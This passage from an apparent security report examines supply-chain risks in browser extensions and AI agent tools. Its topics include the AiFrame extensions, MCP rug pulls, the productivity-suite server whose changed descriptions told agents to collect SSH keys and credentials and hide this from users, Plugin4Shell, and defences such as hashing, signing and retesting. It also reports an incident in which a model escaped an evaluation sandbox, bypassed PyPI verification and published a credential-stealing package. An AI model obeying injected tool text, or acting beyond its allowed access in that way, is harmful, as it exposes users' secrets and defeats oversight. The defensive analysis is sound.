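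Cost is a weak reason to accept that loss. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill on their repository comparison. At that price, a language model could examine all 98,380 skills for less than $1,000. A directory could use a model on every submission and save the more expensive sandbox tests for skills that are popular, request sensitive access or get flagged. Paying people to check the flagged skills would be the larger expense.

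### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, AIR used the fake skill mentioned earlier to test whether scanners and signs of popularity would stop a deceptive skill. AIR called it `brand-landingpage`, presented it as a way to build web pages with Google's Stitch design tool, and aimed it at people without technical training. According to The Hacker News, every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones that the marketplace skills.sh uses.

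The scanners examined only the package that AIR submitted, but how an agent used the skill also depended on material outside it. Three weeks earlier, the security consultancy Trail of Bits had bypassed several of the same scanners. It pointed out that a scanner checks a fixed package, but an attacker can keep revising the package until it passes.

The skill was harmless by design, but AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Because the count is AIR's own, the test is better evidence that the scanners shared a blind spot than of how many people a real attacker would reach.

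### Stars and download counts

AIR submitted its skill to an existing GitHub collection instead of building a reputation for it from scratch. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which users give to projects they like. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's star count. Users had given those stars to a repository of 156 other skills, before AIR's was added.

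Scanner results don't show that popular skills are safer, either. On skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 19% of all skills, 21% of skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars, and 16% of skills with more than 1,000 installs. A directory therefore can't use popularity to predict what its scanners will flag. But most flags are probably false, so these rates don't establish that popular skills are as dangerous as others.

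Xiong and Zhang found that download counts also did not reliably predict which ClawHub skills would still be listed about three weeks later. The relationship reversed when they looked only at skills created before late March. A directory that ranked skills by downloads would be relying on a signal whose meaning changed within months, although staying listed is not the same as being safe.

Most skills have little popularity to measure. In June 2026, 78% of ClawHub's 65,175 skills had no stars and no comments. Of the skills that Xiong and Zhang could analyse, 85% contained text suggesting sensitive capabilities, such as running commands or using the network.

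## Changes in behaviour after approval

A reviewer approves a package, or a remote tool's answers, as they are on the day of the review. The tool can change afterwards in three ways. The publisher can release a new version that installs automatically. The approved version can fetch content or settings from the publisher's server, where the publisher can change them at any time. Or the tool can run entirely on the publisher's machines, where the publisher can change it and the directory has no copy of the code to compare.

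### How extension updates reach users

Chrome checks for extension updates at startup and every few hours, according to Google's *The Chrome Extension update lifecycle*. WonderProxy's *Browser extensions update whenever they feel like it* puts the interval at five hours, based on the Chrome 139 source code. Firefox checks once a day.

Chrome installs an extension's update only when the extension is idle, which means that its pop-up, side panel and options page are closed and its service worker is not running. A service worker is a background script that starts in response to an event and stops soon afterwards. A busy extension may therefore keep its old version until the browser restarts. Companies that manage their employees' browsers can hold an extension at a chosen version.

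A publisher who notices a bad release can roll it back. The store then republishes the previous version under a new version number, and Google's *Rollback a published Chrome Web Store item* explains that this takes less than a minute and needs no review. Browsers still install the restored version on their usual update schedule, so some would run the bad one for another five hours or more.

### What Manifest V3 forbids and what it leaves open

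Under the older rules, an extension could load a script from any web address, and the publisher could replace that script without submitting anything to the store. Manifest V3 requires extensions to bundle all their code. Google's *Deal with remote hosted code violations* defines remotely hosted code as anything the browser executes that comes from outside the extension's files. The definition excludes data, style sheets and settings files.

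Commands can be written as data, however, so the policy also covers some uses of data. Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3* lists three common violations: a script tag that points outside the package, the `eval()` function running text fetched from a server, and an interpreter that carries out complex commands fetched from a server. Suppose Page Notes, the imaginary extension from earlier, downloads this file:

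```json
{ "theme": "dark", "show_toolbar": true }
```

Google allows this, because the package already contains the code for both options. The next file would break the rule if Page Notes carried out whatever steps it listed:

```json
[
  { "do": "read", "from": "inbox" },
  { "do": "send", "to": "notes.example" }
]
```

Much of what an attacker needs falls between these two examples. The malicious Cyberhaven version contained its own code for collecting data but fetched instructions naming the website to collect it from. A reviewer who ran it without those instructions could have seen nothing wrong.

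Google recommends several ways to keep part of an extension on a server. Its *Improving security in Manifest V3* suggests moving logic to a web service, which developers can change without the "extra overhead of resubmitting" to the store. It also allows remote code in a sandboxed iframe, which displays one web page inside another with restricted rights. In the 2022 forum thread *Is injecting an iframe into a webpage fine*, developers discussed replacing an external map script with an iframe that shows a page from the developer's own domain and exchanges messages with the extension.

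There are good reasons to let extensions rely on remote servers. One that offers a chatbot, for example, can't contain the whole language model, so it has to do most of its work on a server. As a safeguard, Google reserves the right to reject an extension if reviewers can't determine its full functionality. Read strictly, this rule would exclude almost every extension that relies on a server, so the protection it gives depends on how reviewers apply it.

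### Fake AI assistants that displayed a remote page

In February 2026 LayerX reported on a group of Chrome extensions that used such a frame. Kahllon's *AiFrame* describes 30 extensions with more than 260,000 users that posed as assistants based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They had different names but the same code, permissions and servers.

The extension that Kahllon analysed covered the current page with a full-screen frame that loaded a page from the operators' server and looked like the extension's own interface. An ordinary website can't read the user's other pages, but this extension would, on request from the frame, extract the title and text of the page the user was viewing and send them to the frame. It could also start voice recognition and return the transcript, though browser permissions may have limited that.

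Fifteen of the extensions had an extra script for Gmail that read the visible text of emails. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent that text to the operators' servers. Natalie Zargarov of LayerX said the fake interfaces also captured whatever people typed into them, including API keys (Underhill, 2026, *Fake AI Chrome Extensions Exposed 260,000 Users, Targeting Gmail*).

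The operators could change much of what the extensions did by editing the remote page, without submitting an update. Kahllon shows that this was possible but gives no example of them doing it. The functions for reading pages and emails were in the package from the start, where a reviewer could find them. Several of the extensions nevertheless had Google's Featured badge. One explanation is that a legitimate summarising tool also has to read the page and send it to a server, so the code alone would not have shown that the operators were dishonest.

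LayerX's list has 32 entries with about 267,000 installs in total, which may overstate the number of users. One entry, with 80,000 installs, is an extension that Google removed on February 6, 2025. An identical copy appeared two weeks later under another name and reached 50,000 installs, so anyone who installed both is counted twice. The campaign continued after LayerX's report, and DomainTools later tied six more extensions to the same servers, including a fake two-factor authentication app, and found what looked like another re-upload (SC Media's *‘AiFrame’ browser attacks continue with fake authenticator, converter extensions*).

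Google could close part of this gap with a narrower rule that lets remote pages display results but not trigger functions that read other pages. Users would start those functions from a button inside the extension package. Developers would have to rewrite some legitimate extensions, and the operators would still receive any text users chose to send.

### Tool servers that change after approval

Security researchers use the term "rug pull" for a tool that is harmless when approved but changes afterwards. The publisher of a tool server can change both the descriptions that the model reads before it acts and the answers that it reads afterwards. For example, the publisher of the weather server could wait until after approval to add the instruction about the user's home address.

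An MCP server that supports notices of changes to its list of tools should send them to subscribed clients. Since the July 2026 revision, clients have had to opt in to each type of notice (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes), and servers must not send types that a client has not requested. The notice doesn't describe the change, and a client that receives one fetches the list again. Each list also comes with a suggested time for which the client may reuse it, which is five minutes in the MCP project's example.

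These rules keep the model's list of tools current, but they don't require the client to show the user what changed or to ask for approval again. They also rely on the server to report its own changes. A malicious server can skip the report, and the client would then receive the new description the next time it fetched the list.

*MCP-38*, a March 2026 catalogue of threats to MCP systems, states that current clients don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Individual clients may have improved since. The available accounts of two code editors cover whether they reload tools, but not whether they ask the user. Zed reloads them automatically when it receives a notice that the tool list has changed, according to Sørnes and Zubiaga in *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*. Cursor users complain in a forum thread, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*,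 that it ignores these notices during a session.

The complaints come from developers with ordinary reasons to change a server's list of tools. They describe, for example, a server that offers only a login tool until the user signs in, then adds the others. A client that required new approval for every change would interrupt these users too. Skills raise the same problem more simply, because the first approval also covers later edits to the text.

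Many servers in the official MCP Registry change between versions. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changes to their description, packages or web addresses, and 40.6% had at least one "silent change", Kraishan's term for a change in meaning or destination while the identifiers stay the same. The 40.6% must include many harmless edits, because any rewritten description counts.

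A more worrying group of 370 servers, or 4.2%, kept the same name in the registry but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan does not claim that any of these moves was malicious and expects most were routine. But the registry can't distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify clients that have already installed the server. Among servers that changed, the median time to the first change was under a day, so a review at installation could be out of date the same day.

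Even these figures exclude edits to tool descriptions, the changes that affect a model most. The registry stores a description of each server but not the definitions of its tools, so a publisher can rewrite every tool description and the registry will have no record of it.

### A server that changed after three calls

In August 2026, the security company Pillar reported a server that hid its malicious descriptions until someone had used it. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) gives the first-hand account, based on the server's public source code and tests of the live service with harmless requests.

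The server, named productivity-suite, offered two working tools, one for formatting text and one for summarising it. It counted each client's tool calls, and after the third it returned different tool descriptions and prompts. These contained instructions for the agent to look for SSH keys, cloud credentials, shell history and other sensitive files on the user's machine, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who listed the tools and tried each once would have made only two calls, too few to trigger the change.

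On August 10, a single GitHub account tried to spread the server by proposing 23 changes to other people's projects in 74 minutes. Seventeen added the remote server to a project's configuration, four pointed to a hidden local script, and two were requests for a directory listing. When Fogel reviewed the proposals, maintainers had merged none of them, 19 were closed and four were still open. Fogel reports no victims, so the case is evidence that the method works and that someone tried to use it, but not that they stole anything.

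The server also broke a two-week-old MCP rule. The July revision allows a tool list to change over time but not as a side effect of other requests. A directory could test for this by fetching the list with two clients that have the same access, one of which has already made some calls. If the list changes only for that client, the server has broken the rule, and nobody needs to judge whether the new text is malicious. An attacker could respond by waiting for 300 calls instead of three, or by changing the list on a set date.

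Reading the source code would have exposed this server, because the attacker chose to put the malicious text in its public repository. But a remote server can run code entirely different from the code its publisher shows, as OX Security points out in The Hacker News.

### Comparing versions and stored descriptions

Google reviews every update to a Chrome extension, but the malicious versions of Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet passed review. Comparing each version with the previous one would make review easier. The changes amounted to two files for Cyberhaven and one new line for postmark-mcp. Comparison works less well on compressed code, where a small edit can rearrange a whole file, and reviewers must still recognise that a change is harmful.

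For tool servers, Kraishan recommends that the registry store each version's tool definitions and publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form. A move to a new host would require the user's consent. Until then, clients can keep their own record of the address they first approved and warn the user if it changes.

Fogel makes a similar proposal for descriptions. The client would record a fingerprint of each tool's definition at approval. If the fingerprint later changed, the client would show the user the change and require new approval before the tool could influence sensitive actions.

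A small firm, Workloft, runs a version of this check every day on the servers its agents use. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes the scan, which stores a hash of each approved tool's name, description and input format, reports any change, and searches the text for suspicious instructions. The scan caught all 20 poisoned tools the firm had planted and flagged none of 42 real ones. The firm designed both the scan and the planted attacks, so a stranger's attack would probably be harder to catch. If a server was already malicious at the first scan, the scan records the malicious text as approved.

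Comparing tool descriptions with stored copies would have revealed the change in productivity-suite at the first fetch after the third call. It would miss a server that changed only its prompts, which MCP clients request separately, unless the client stored those too. It also doesn't cover a server's answers, and the postmark-mcp server could have begun copying emails without changing its description.

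### Testing live servers again

Repeated testing can detect some changes in a tool's answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, describe a method that works in four steps:

1. When someone approves a tool, the system sends it a range of valid test inputs and stores the answers.
2. Before a later use, it picks some of those inputs at random and sends them again, without revealing the choice in advance.
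3. It removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new answers with the stored ones.
4. If they differ too much, it refuses to use the tool.

Chen and colleagues tested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, keeping each server's version fixed. Seven tools still gave different answers over time. Three of the seven changed after the researchers reinstalled the same version, possibly because the installation fetched newer copies of other packages. The researchers don't present the changes as attacks, but the changes show that a fixed version number doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour.

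The method's success depends on the test inputs. With 32 random inputs, an exact comparison wrongly accepted 0.6% of altered replacements for eight tools, and with 64 it accepted none. Altered versions of two other tools passed every time because no stored input triggered the difference. In a trial with a working agent, the check reduced the tasks that received corrupted data from 15 of 16 to 9.

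A tool that gives correct answers while secretly sending data elsewhere also passes repeated testing, so this method would have missed postmark-mcp. Tools that send messages or spend money are hard to test because each test may have real effects. The method suits tools that look things up, where the harm is a wrong answer.

### Staged release and waiting periods

Stores could also limit how many people receive a new version before anyone has had time to examine it. In Chrome's store, the publisher of an extension with more than 10,000 users can choose to send an update to only a percentage of them, according to Google's *Update your Chrome Web Store item*. The publisher can later change the percentage without another review, according to Google's *Introducing a new Chrome Web Store API*.

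This protects users from a publisher's honest mistakes but not from a thief, who can choose 100%. To stop attacks, the store would have to impose the limit itself.

The example below uses figures from the Cyberhaven attack to estimate what delaying or staging updates would achieve. In that attack, at most 400,000 users were exposed, and the malicious update was live for a little over 25 hours and detected after about 22. The example compares immediate release, release to 5% of users for 48 hours, and a 72-hour wait before anyone gets the update.

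The result depends on how someone detects the fault. If the publisher notices an upload it did not make, or a researcher examines the waiting package, detection could take 22 hours whether or not any users have the update. Suppose instead that the only warning comes from the update's effects on users' browsers, and that the chance of a warning grows with the number of users and the hours they run it. In the real case, 400,000 users over 22.4 hours make about 9 million user-hours. A release to 5% of users produces only 960,000 in 48 hours, about a ninth as many, so on average the update would reach everyone before the warning came.

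| Policy | Users exposed if someone checks the upload | Users exposed if only its effects give warning |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | Up to 400,000 | Up to 400,000, detected after 22 hours |
| 5% for 48 hours | Up to 20,000 | Up to 400,000, detected after about 68 hours |
| 72-hour wait | 0 | Up to 400,000, detected after about 94 hours |

If nobody inspects an update during the waiting period before its release, the wait only postpones an attack. A store that introduces a waiting period should therefore let outside researchers download the pending package, and notify the publisher of every upload through a channel that a thief with upload rights can't turn off. Releasing the update to 5% of users first is a useful compromise when a fault is hard to spot in the code but obvious in use, such as advertisements appearing on every page.

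Both policies also delay urgent security fixes. Ctrl.blog describes a flaw in the password manager LastPass that could let a malicious website copy all of a user's passwords. Nine hours after the company released a fix for Firefox, only one of the writer's six computers had installed it, which the writer considered unacceptable. A 72-hour wait would be eight times as long. For an extension with 400,000 users, it would add 28.8 million user-hours of exposure to a known flaw, nearly three times the maximum exposure in the Cyberhaven attack. An unpatched flaw is usually less dangerous per hour than working malware, but stores handle far more legitimate updates than malicious ones.

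Staging can also obstruct fixes to the older version during a rollout. In March 2026, a developer planned to send version 5.0.0 of an extension to 5% of its users and wanted to know whether the other 95% could get an urgent fix to version 4.2.16 in the meantime. Brunot (2026), in *Staged rollout to 5%*, concluded from Google's documentation that this seemed impossible.

Exempting security fixes from the wait would help, but attackers would label their updates as security fixes. The store could grant the exemption only after a person had read the changes and the publisher had separately confirmed the release. Rollbacks need no wait, since the earlier version has already been public.

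These delays do little against code that stays dormant. The DarkSpectre extension for Edge that waited three days before acting would have done nothing harmful during a 72-hour hold, and an attacker who knew of a longer hold could set a longer timer. Code can stay inactive for years, which is longer than users would tolerate waiting. Researchers could still find dormant code by reading the package, but the package may contain little to find if the harmful part arrives later from the publisher's server, as it did with QuickLens. When a publisher changes a remote page or tool server, the store has no new version to hold back.

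## Signatures, publisher identity and pinned versions

Reviewing a tool protects users only if they receive the version the reviewer examined. Stores and directories try to ensure this by signing packages, checking who owns a name and recording the exact version they approved. A malicious tool can pass all three checks, because none of them covers what the tool does.

### What a signature proves

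A signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one private and publishes the other. If the publisher of Page Notes signed version 1.0, the process would go like this:

1. A program calculates the package's hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash is always 256 bits long, and changing one letter of the package produces a completely different hash.
2. The program uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, which travels with the package.
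3. The user's browser calculates the hash of the package it received.
4. The browser uses the public key to check that the signature belongs to that hash.

A successful check shows where the package came from, because only someone with the private key could have made the signature. It also shows that the package has not changed since it was signed, because any change would have changed the hash.

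A valid signature does not show that the signer had good intentions, that the code is safe, or that the person using the key was its owner rather than a thief. The malicious versions of the Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet extensions both had valid signatures. An old version with a known security flaw keeps its valid signature, so a browser also has to compare version numbers to avoid downgrading to it.

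The check needs a trustworthy copy of the public key, too. An attacker who can replace both the package and the key can make the check succeed. Hashes have the same weakness when a project publishes them next to its downloads. In 2026 an attacker stole a token belonging to Trivy, Aqua's security scanner, and published a malicious code editor extension that tried to use AI coding agents on developers' machines to collect sensitive information. According to Pillar Security, the attacker also deleted 97 of the project's releases from GitHub, along with the checksums (published hashes) used to verify them. Someone with the same access could have replaced those checksums with ones for malicious files.

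### Signing in Chrome and Firefox

Chrome derives an extension's ID from the public key used to verify its signature. It takes the first 128 bits of the key's hash and writes them as 32 letters. A package signed with a different key has a different ID, so Chrome won't install it as an update to the original. Packages from the store also carry a signature made with the store's own key, which lets Chrome verify where they came from. On Windows and macOS, Chrome normally refuses packages from anywhere else, although developers can load their own and companies can make exceptions.

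Mozilla announced in 2015 that Firefox would require extensions to carry Mozilla's signature. Firefox 43, released that December, disabled unsigned extensions by default. Users could override the rule until August 2016, when Firefox 48 removed the option from the standard version.

Unlike Google, Mozilla separates signing from distribution. A developer can submit an extension to Mozilla, get it signed after automated checks, and offer it on their own website without listing it in Mozilla's store. Mozilla therefore gets a copy of every extension that ordinary Firefox users can install permanently, and it can later block any of them, including those installed from other sites. But its signature on a self-distributed extension is weak evidence of safety, because a person may never have looked at the code.

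Central signing also creates a single point of failure. In May 2019 Mozilla let a certificate in its signing system expire, and Firefox disabled nearly all of its users' extensions, including ad blockers and password managers, even though the extensions had not changed.

A developer's own signature would have stopped the Cyberhaven intruder, which the store's signature did not do. However, a developer who loses the key may be unable to publish updates, and a browser can't easily determine which of hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar keys to trust. Google's optional verified uploads are the better arrangement because they combine the two signatures and users need to trust only the store's key.

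### Four guarantees for agent tools

Agent tools come from many sources, and no single organisation does for all of them what Google does for Chrome extensions. A tool may have a verified name, a signed package, a build record or a pinned commit, but having one does not imply having the others.

#### A verified name

The official MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under. A publisher who logs in to GitHub as `ana-tools` can use names that begin with `io.github.ana-tools/`. To use names that begin with `com.example/`, a publisher has to prove control of `example.com` by placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or on its website, then signing in with the matching private key.

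The registry also checks that the package belongs with the name. A shortened entry for a local tool server might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.ana-tools/pdf-server",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@ana-tools/pdf-server",
    "version": "1.0.0"
  }]
}
```

The npm package's manifest must contain the same server name as the entry, in a field called `mcpName`. Without this rule, anyone could create an entry that claimed somebody else's package.

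These checks show that the publisher controlled an account or domain at the time of publication, but not the publisher's real-world identity. A check based on a username can't distinguish the original owner from someone who registered the name after the owner gave it up.

Opening an account is also weak evidence of identity. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July. During a cybersecurity evaluation, the model Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet, registered an account at PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, and got around its email and phone verification. It then published a package that stole credentials. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. A name check would have passed, because the package did belong to that account.

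#### A signed package

npm signs every package version with its own key. This lets users detect a copy that somebody altered after npm accepted it, but npm would also have signed the malicious version of postmark-mcp. Publishers can sign the packaged local servers that Claude's desktop application installs, but a skill has no standard field for a signature.

#### A build record

Developers often publish source code in one place and a finished package in another, and the two can differ. A build record, usually called provenance, links them. On npm it works as follows:

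1. The developer has a cloud service such as GitHub's build the package from a repository.
2. The service confirms which repository, commit and build instructions it used.
3. A short-lived key signs a statement that links those details to the package's hash.
4. A public log stores the statement, so that nobody can quietly change it later.

The malicious release of The Great Suspender did not match its public source code. If users had required a build record, the buyer would have had to put the malicious code in the public source. Someone would still have had to read that source to find it. npm also lets developers publish packages without a build record.

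A build record also can't show that an attacker took over the build system. The Hacker News' *Developer Security* reports that LiteLLM, the maker of a popular Python package, accidentally published a master key in a public GitHub repository in May 2026. An attacker used the key to hijack the company's release process and publish a malicious version. A hijacked build process can produce a completely genuine record, though that record would still direct investigators to the commit and instructions the attacker used.

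Attackers can find such keys with little difficulty. Li and colleagues cite a July 2026 campaign whose skills collected package registry tokens and other credentials, and were installed more than 1.7 million times before the campaign was disrupted. Each stolen token could let the thief publish under another developer's verified name.

#### A pinned commit

A commit is a saved snapshot of a project in Git, the system that most developers use to track changes to code. Each commit has a 40-character hash. A plugin marketplace can record the hash of the commit it reviewed, as in this invented entry:

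```json
{
  "name": "pdf-tools",
  "source": {
    "source": "url",
    "url": "https://git.example/ana/pdf-tools.git",
    "sha": "9f2c1e7ab04d5c8836e1f0a2b7d94c6e5013fa8d"
  }
}
```

A commit hash is more reliable than a version label. Git calls these labels tags, and anyone with sufficient rights to a repository can move one to a different commit. Attackers with a stolen credential did this to 75 tags of trivy-action, which runs Aqua's scanner during automated builds. Projects that requested one of those tags could then receive malicious code under a familiar version number, while projects that had pinned the full hash of an earlier commit would not.

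Git normally calculates these hashes with SHA-1. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could in theory prepare a harmless version and a malicious one with the same hash. Git now detects the known form of that attack, and the more practical danger for a marketplace is an agent that never compares the hashes.

Pinning covers only the files in the commit. Li and colleagues point out that a pinned skill can still include instructions to run a script that downloads other code. A pinned plugin can start a local tool server from npm without specifying a version. Pinning also keeps users on a flawed version until someone reviews the fix and records a new hash.

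### Impostors with valid names

In 2026, the FakeGit campaign used fake repositories and directory listings to impersonate skills and tool servers. The attackers could copy what users recognise, such as a name, description or logo, and post it from their own accounts, so they did not need access to the real publishers' accounts.

Verified names would stop the most direct kind of impersonation. If a company publishes its tool server as `com.example/calendar`, an impostor who doesn't control `example.com` can't publish a server under `com.example/`. The impostor also can't attach the company's npm package to a fake entry, because the package contains the company's server name.

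But the impostor could register `example-tools.com` or the GitHub username `example-official` and pass the same checks, because they would control that name. A user who searched for "Example calendar" and saw both entries would need to know which name the real company used. Verification could even make the fake entry more convincing if the directory showed a tick with no explanation of what had been verified.

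Verified names in one registry also don't protect people who install from elsewhere. A fake GitHub repository can include installation instructions, and a user who follows them may never see an entry in the MCP Registry.

Brand names can also mislead developers about who published an extension in a code editor's catalogue. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an extension for Cursor, an AI code editor, that used the name of Anthropic's coding agent. The extension installed a backdoor that gave the attacker lasting remote access to the computer. A valid signature from the extension's real publisher would not have helped a developer who believed that the publisher was Anthropic.

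Agents may be worse than people at telling a real publisher from a fake one. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier on Security, 2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers recorded which programs started each installation of their test code. These included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth". Such an agent could follow the instructions in a convincing fake repository without checking the publisher's name.

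Models can also generate names for packages that don't exist. An attacker who registers one before an agent tries to install it becomes its rightful owner, so the name check succeeds.

Companies can make verified names more useful by listing the exact names of their official tools on their own websites. Directories could then show a brand's name only on listings that the brand's domain links to. Small publishers would benefit less from this, because few users know their domains. A business could also let its agents install only tools whose full names are on a list approved by a person. An impostor would then have to get onto that list, which is harder than appearing in search results.

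### Plugin4Shell

On September 17, 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) handled pinned plugins. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make these agents install unreviewed code, even though the marketplace had pinned a reviewed commit.

The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check that they had received it. Git can resolve such a request in more than one way, so a repository's owner could make it return different code. Because the request succeeded, the agents reported a normal installation at the pinned version. This could happen even if the marketplace's review and recorded hash were both correct.

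The repair is to check the result before using any of it:

```text
expected = the commit the marketplace pinned
actual   = the commit that Git has just delivered
if actual is not the same as expected:
    stop, and install nothing
```

AIR's proposed fix is one line of code. It belongs in the agent because the agent downloads the files after the marketplace's role has ended. A marketplace could block the main form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, whose naming rules prevent it. But that would exclude other hosts that the agents officially support, and AIR notes that it would not protect Gemini CLI users, where the flaw took a slightly different form.

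Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so either could have replaced a harmless plugin with a malicious one at the next update without the user clicking on anything.

The four products' makers responded differently after AIR told them about the flaw in June:

| Agent | Response | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on June 17 | 2.1.179 |
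| Codex | OpenAI released a fix, which AIR verified on August 12 | 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had released no fix by September 17 | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on August 4 that it would not fix a product it was retiring | None planned |

According to AIR, Microsoft had not responded since June. As of September 27, no changelog entry indicated that Copilot checked which commit it had received, and Trent's October 26 article mentions no later fix. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to changes in the repository's branches. The pin stored by the marketplace was immune, but a branch change could still affect which files Copilot installed.

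Google moved most individual users from Gemini CLI to a replacement, Antigravity CLI, in June. Retiring a product is a reasonable way to stop maintaining it, but anyone who still uses Gemini CLI has a known flaw that won't be patched.

The two companies that fixed the flaw said little about it. OpenAI's changelog includes the line "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts". Anthropic's release notes for version 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this fix. A company that installs updates early only when the notes mention a security problem would have had no reason to hurry. As of September 18, the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking vulnerabilities, and none of the four vendors had published a security advisory.

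AIR claims in its headline that millions of agents were affected. Millions of people plausibly use the four products, but far fewer were in immediate danger, because an attacker also had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used. For three of the four agents, that repository had to be somewhere other than GitHub. AIR built working demonstrations of the attack, but it also sells a marketplace that it says was unaffected. It calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem, but ClawHavoc and postmark-mcp came earlier, so the claim is hard to accept unless "vulnerability" refers only to flaws in the agents' own software.

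Even so, the flaw matters because four companies made the same mistake in the step that was supposed to enforce the review. A directory can test for it without reading an agent's code by offering the agent a harmless plugin whose contents don't match the pin and checking whether the agent refuses to install it. Any directory that advertises pinned versions should run this test on each agent it supports and repeat it when the agent's installer changes.

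Until an agent passes, users can limit their exposure by choosing plugins hosted on GitHub and turning off automatic plugin updates. With automatic updates off, a plugin can't be replaced unless the user clicks to update it, but that manual update could still deliver the wrong code.

### Why a remote server is harder to pin

When a client connects to a remote tool server, it checks the server's certificate, which shows that the server currently controls the domain in its address, so the client can be reasonably sure whose server it has reached. The connection is also encrypted, so nobody in between can alter the messages.

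A directory can't pin a remote server's code by hash, because it never receives the code. A version number doesn't solve this, since the publisher can change the program and keep the number. Red Hat (2026) points out that changing what a server returns "requires no commit, passes no review". If a plugin is pinned to a commit that contains the server's address, the pin will still match even after the server at that address has changed completely.

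Attested execution could provide something closer to a pin. The server runs in a protected part of a processor, which calculates a hash of the program as it loads and signs that hash with a key built into the chip. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with the one a reviewer approved. If the publisher loads a different program, the hashes don't match and the client can refuse to connect.

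This would catch a publisher who showed reviewers one program and ran another. The comparison would mean little unless the reviewer had the source code and could confirm that it produces the approved program. The approved program could still fetch instructions from a database or pass requests to an ordinary server elsewhere, so reviewers would have to look for such connections. Clients would also have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have extracted signing keys from such systems by attaching equipment to the machine, and a dishonest publisher could do the same to its own hardware. Running the server at an independent cloud company would reduce that risk.

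Signing tool descriptions would be cheaper than methods that require publishers to have special hardware. The directory would sign each tool's name, description and input format after reviewing them, and the client would reject any definition without a valid signature. Signing each tool separately would let a server show only a login tool at first and the others later, without asking the user to approve every change.

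It matters whether the publisher or the directory signs a tool's description. The publisher of productivity-suite, the server that changed its descriptions after three calls, could have signed the malicious versions with its own key but could not have forged the directory's signature. Requiring the directory's signature would mean the directory has to review every edit to a description, so it could begin with tools that send messages, spend money or read private files.

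Like comparisons with stored descriptions, signed descriptions would not cover the server's answers or what it does with the user's data.

### What each guarantee would stop

The table applies only if the client performs every check correctly and stops if one fails. A "stolen key" means any credential that lets an attacker publish as the real publisher, and a "swapped version" means code or text delivered in place of what a reviewer approved.

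| Guarantee | Stolen key | Dishonest owner | Impostor | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store's signature | No; the store signs the thief's upload | No | No; a lookalike gets a signature too | Detects changes made after signing |
| Developer's own signature | Stops a thief who lacks the signing key | No | Only if the client knows the real key | Stops outsiders, but not the owner |
| Verified name | No | No | Protects the exact name, but not lookalikes | No |
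| Build record | Can expose an unusual build, but not a hijacked one | Shows which source to inspect | Only if someone checks the repository | Links the package to one commit |
| Pinned commit | Yes, until someone approves a new pin | Yes, until someone approves a new pin | No, if the pin points to the fake | Yes, for files in the commit |
| Attested execution | Yes, for the server's program | Mostly, apart from attacks on the hardware | No, if the reviewer approved the fake | Yes for the program, no for outside data |
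| Descriptions signed by the directory | Protects descriptions only | Protects descriptions only | No, if the directory signed the fake | Protects descriptions only |

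## What extension permissions limit and what users understand

Permissions restrict what an extension's code can do once it runs. A signature or a pinned commit does not, though it can show that a user received the code a reviewer approved. The browser enforces permissions on every extension, so they still apply after a thief or a buyer takes over the listing.

### A design for honest but buggy extensions

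Firefox once gave every extension the full privileges of the user's account, so an extension could write to any file and start other programs. A malicious website could take over the computer by exploiting a bug in an extension. *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* (Barth et al., 2010) examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 88% needed less than full privileges and 76% used more powerful browser functions than necessary. The paper proposed a new extension system, which Google adopted for Chrome.

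Gmail Checker, an early Chrome extension that interacted with Gmail, shows how the design works. Suppose an attacker sends the user an email containing code meant to exploit a bug in the extension. The attack would have to get past three defences:

1. Isolation: the part of the extension that runs inside the page, called a content script, keeps its functions and variables separate from the page's. The page and the script can both change what the user sees, but the page can't call the script's functions.
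2. Privilege separation: if the attacker takes over the content script anyway, it has few privileges of its own. The more powerful part, the core, runs in a separate process and exchanges messages with the script.
3. Least privilege: if the attacker reaches the core too, the browser still allows only what the manifest declares. Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009) explains that an attacker who compromised Gmail Checker would not gain access to the user's bank.

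Google did not expect this to stop an author who meant harm. In the same post, Adam Barth points out that well-intentioned extensions do the same things as malicious ones, such as recording passwords and sending them to a server. Google relied on its store to deal with malicious authors, whose extensions Barth expected to get poor reputations and struggle to attract users. Urban VPN Proxy's popularity and high rating make that expectation hard to maintain.

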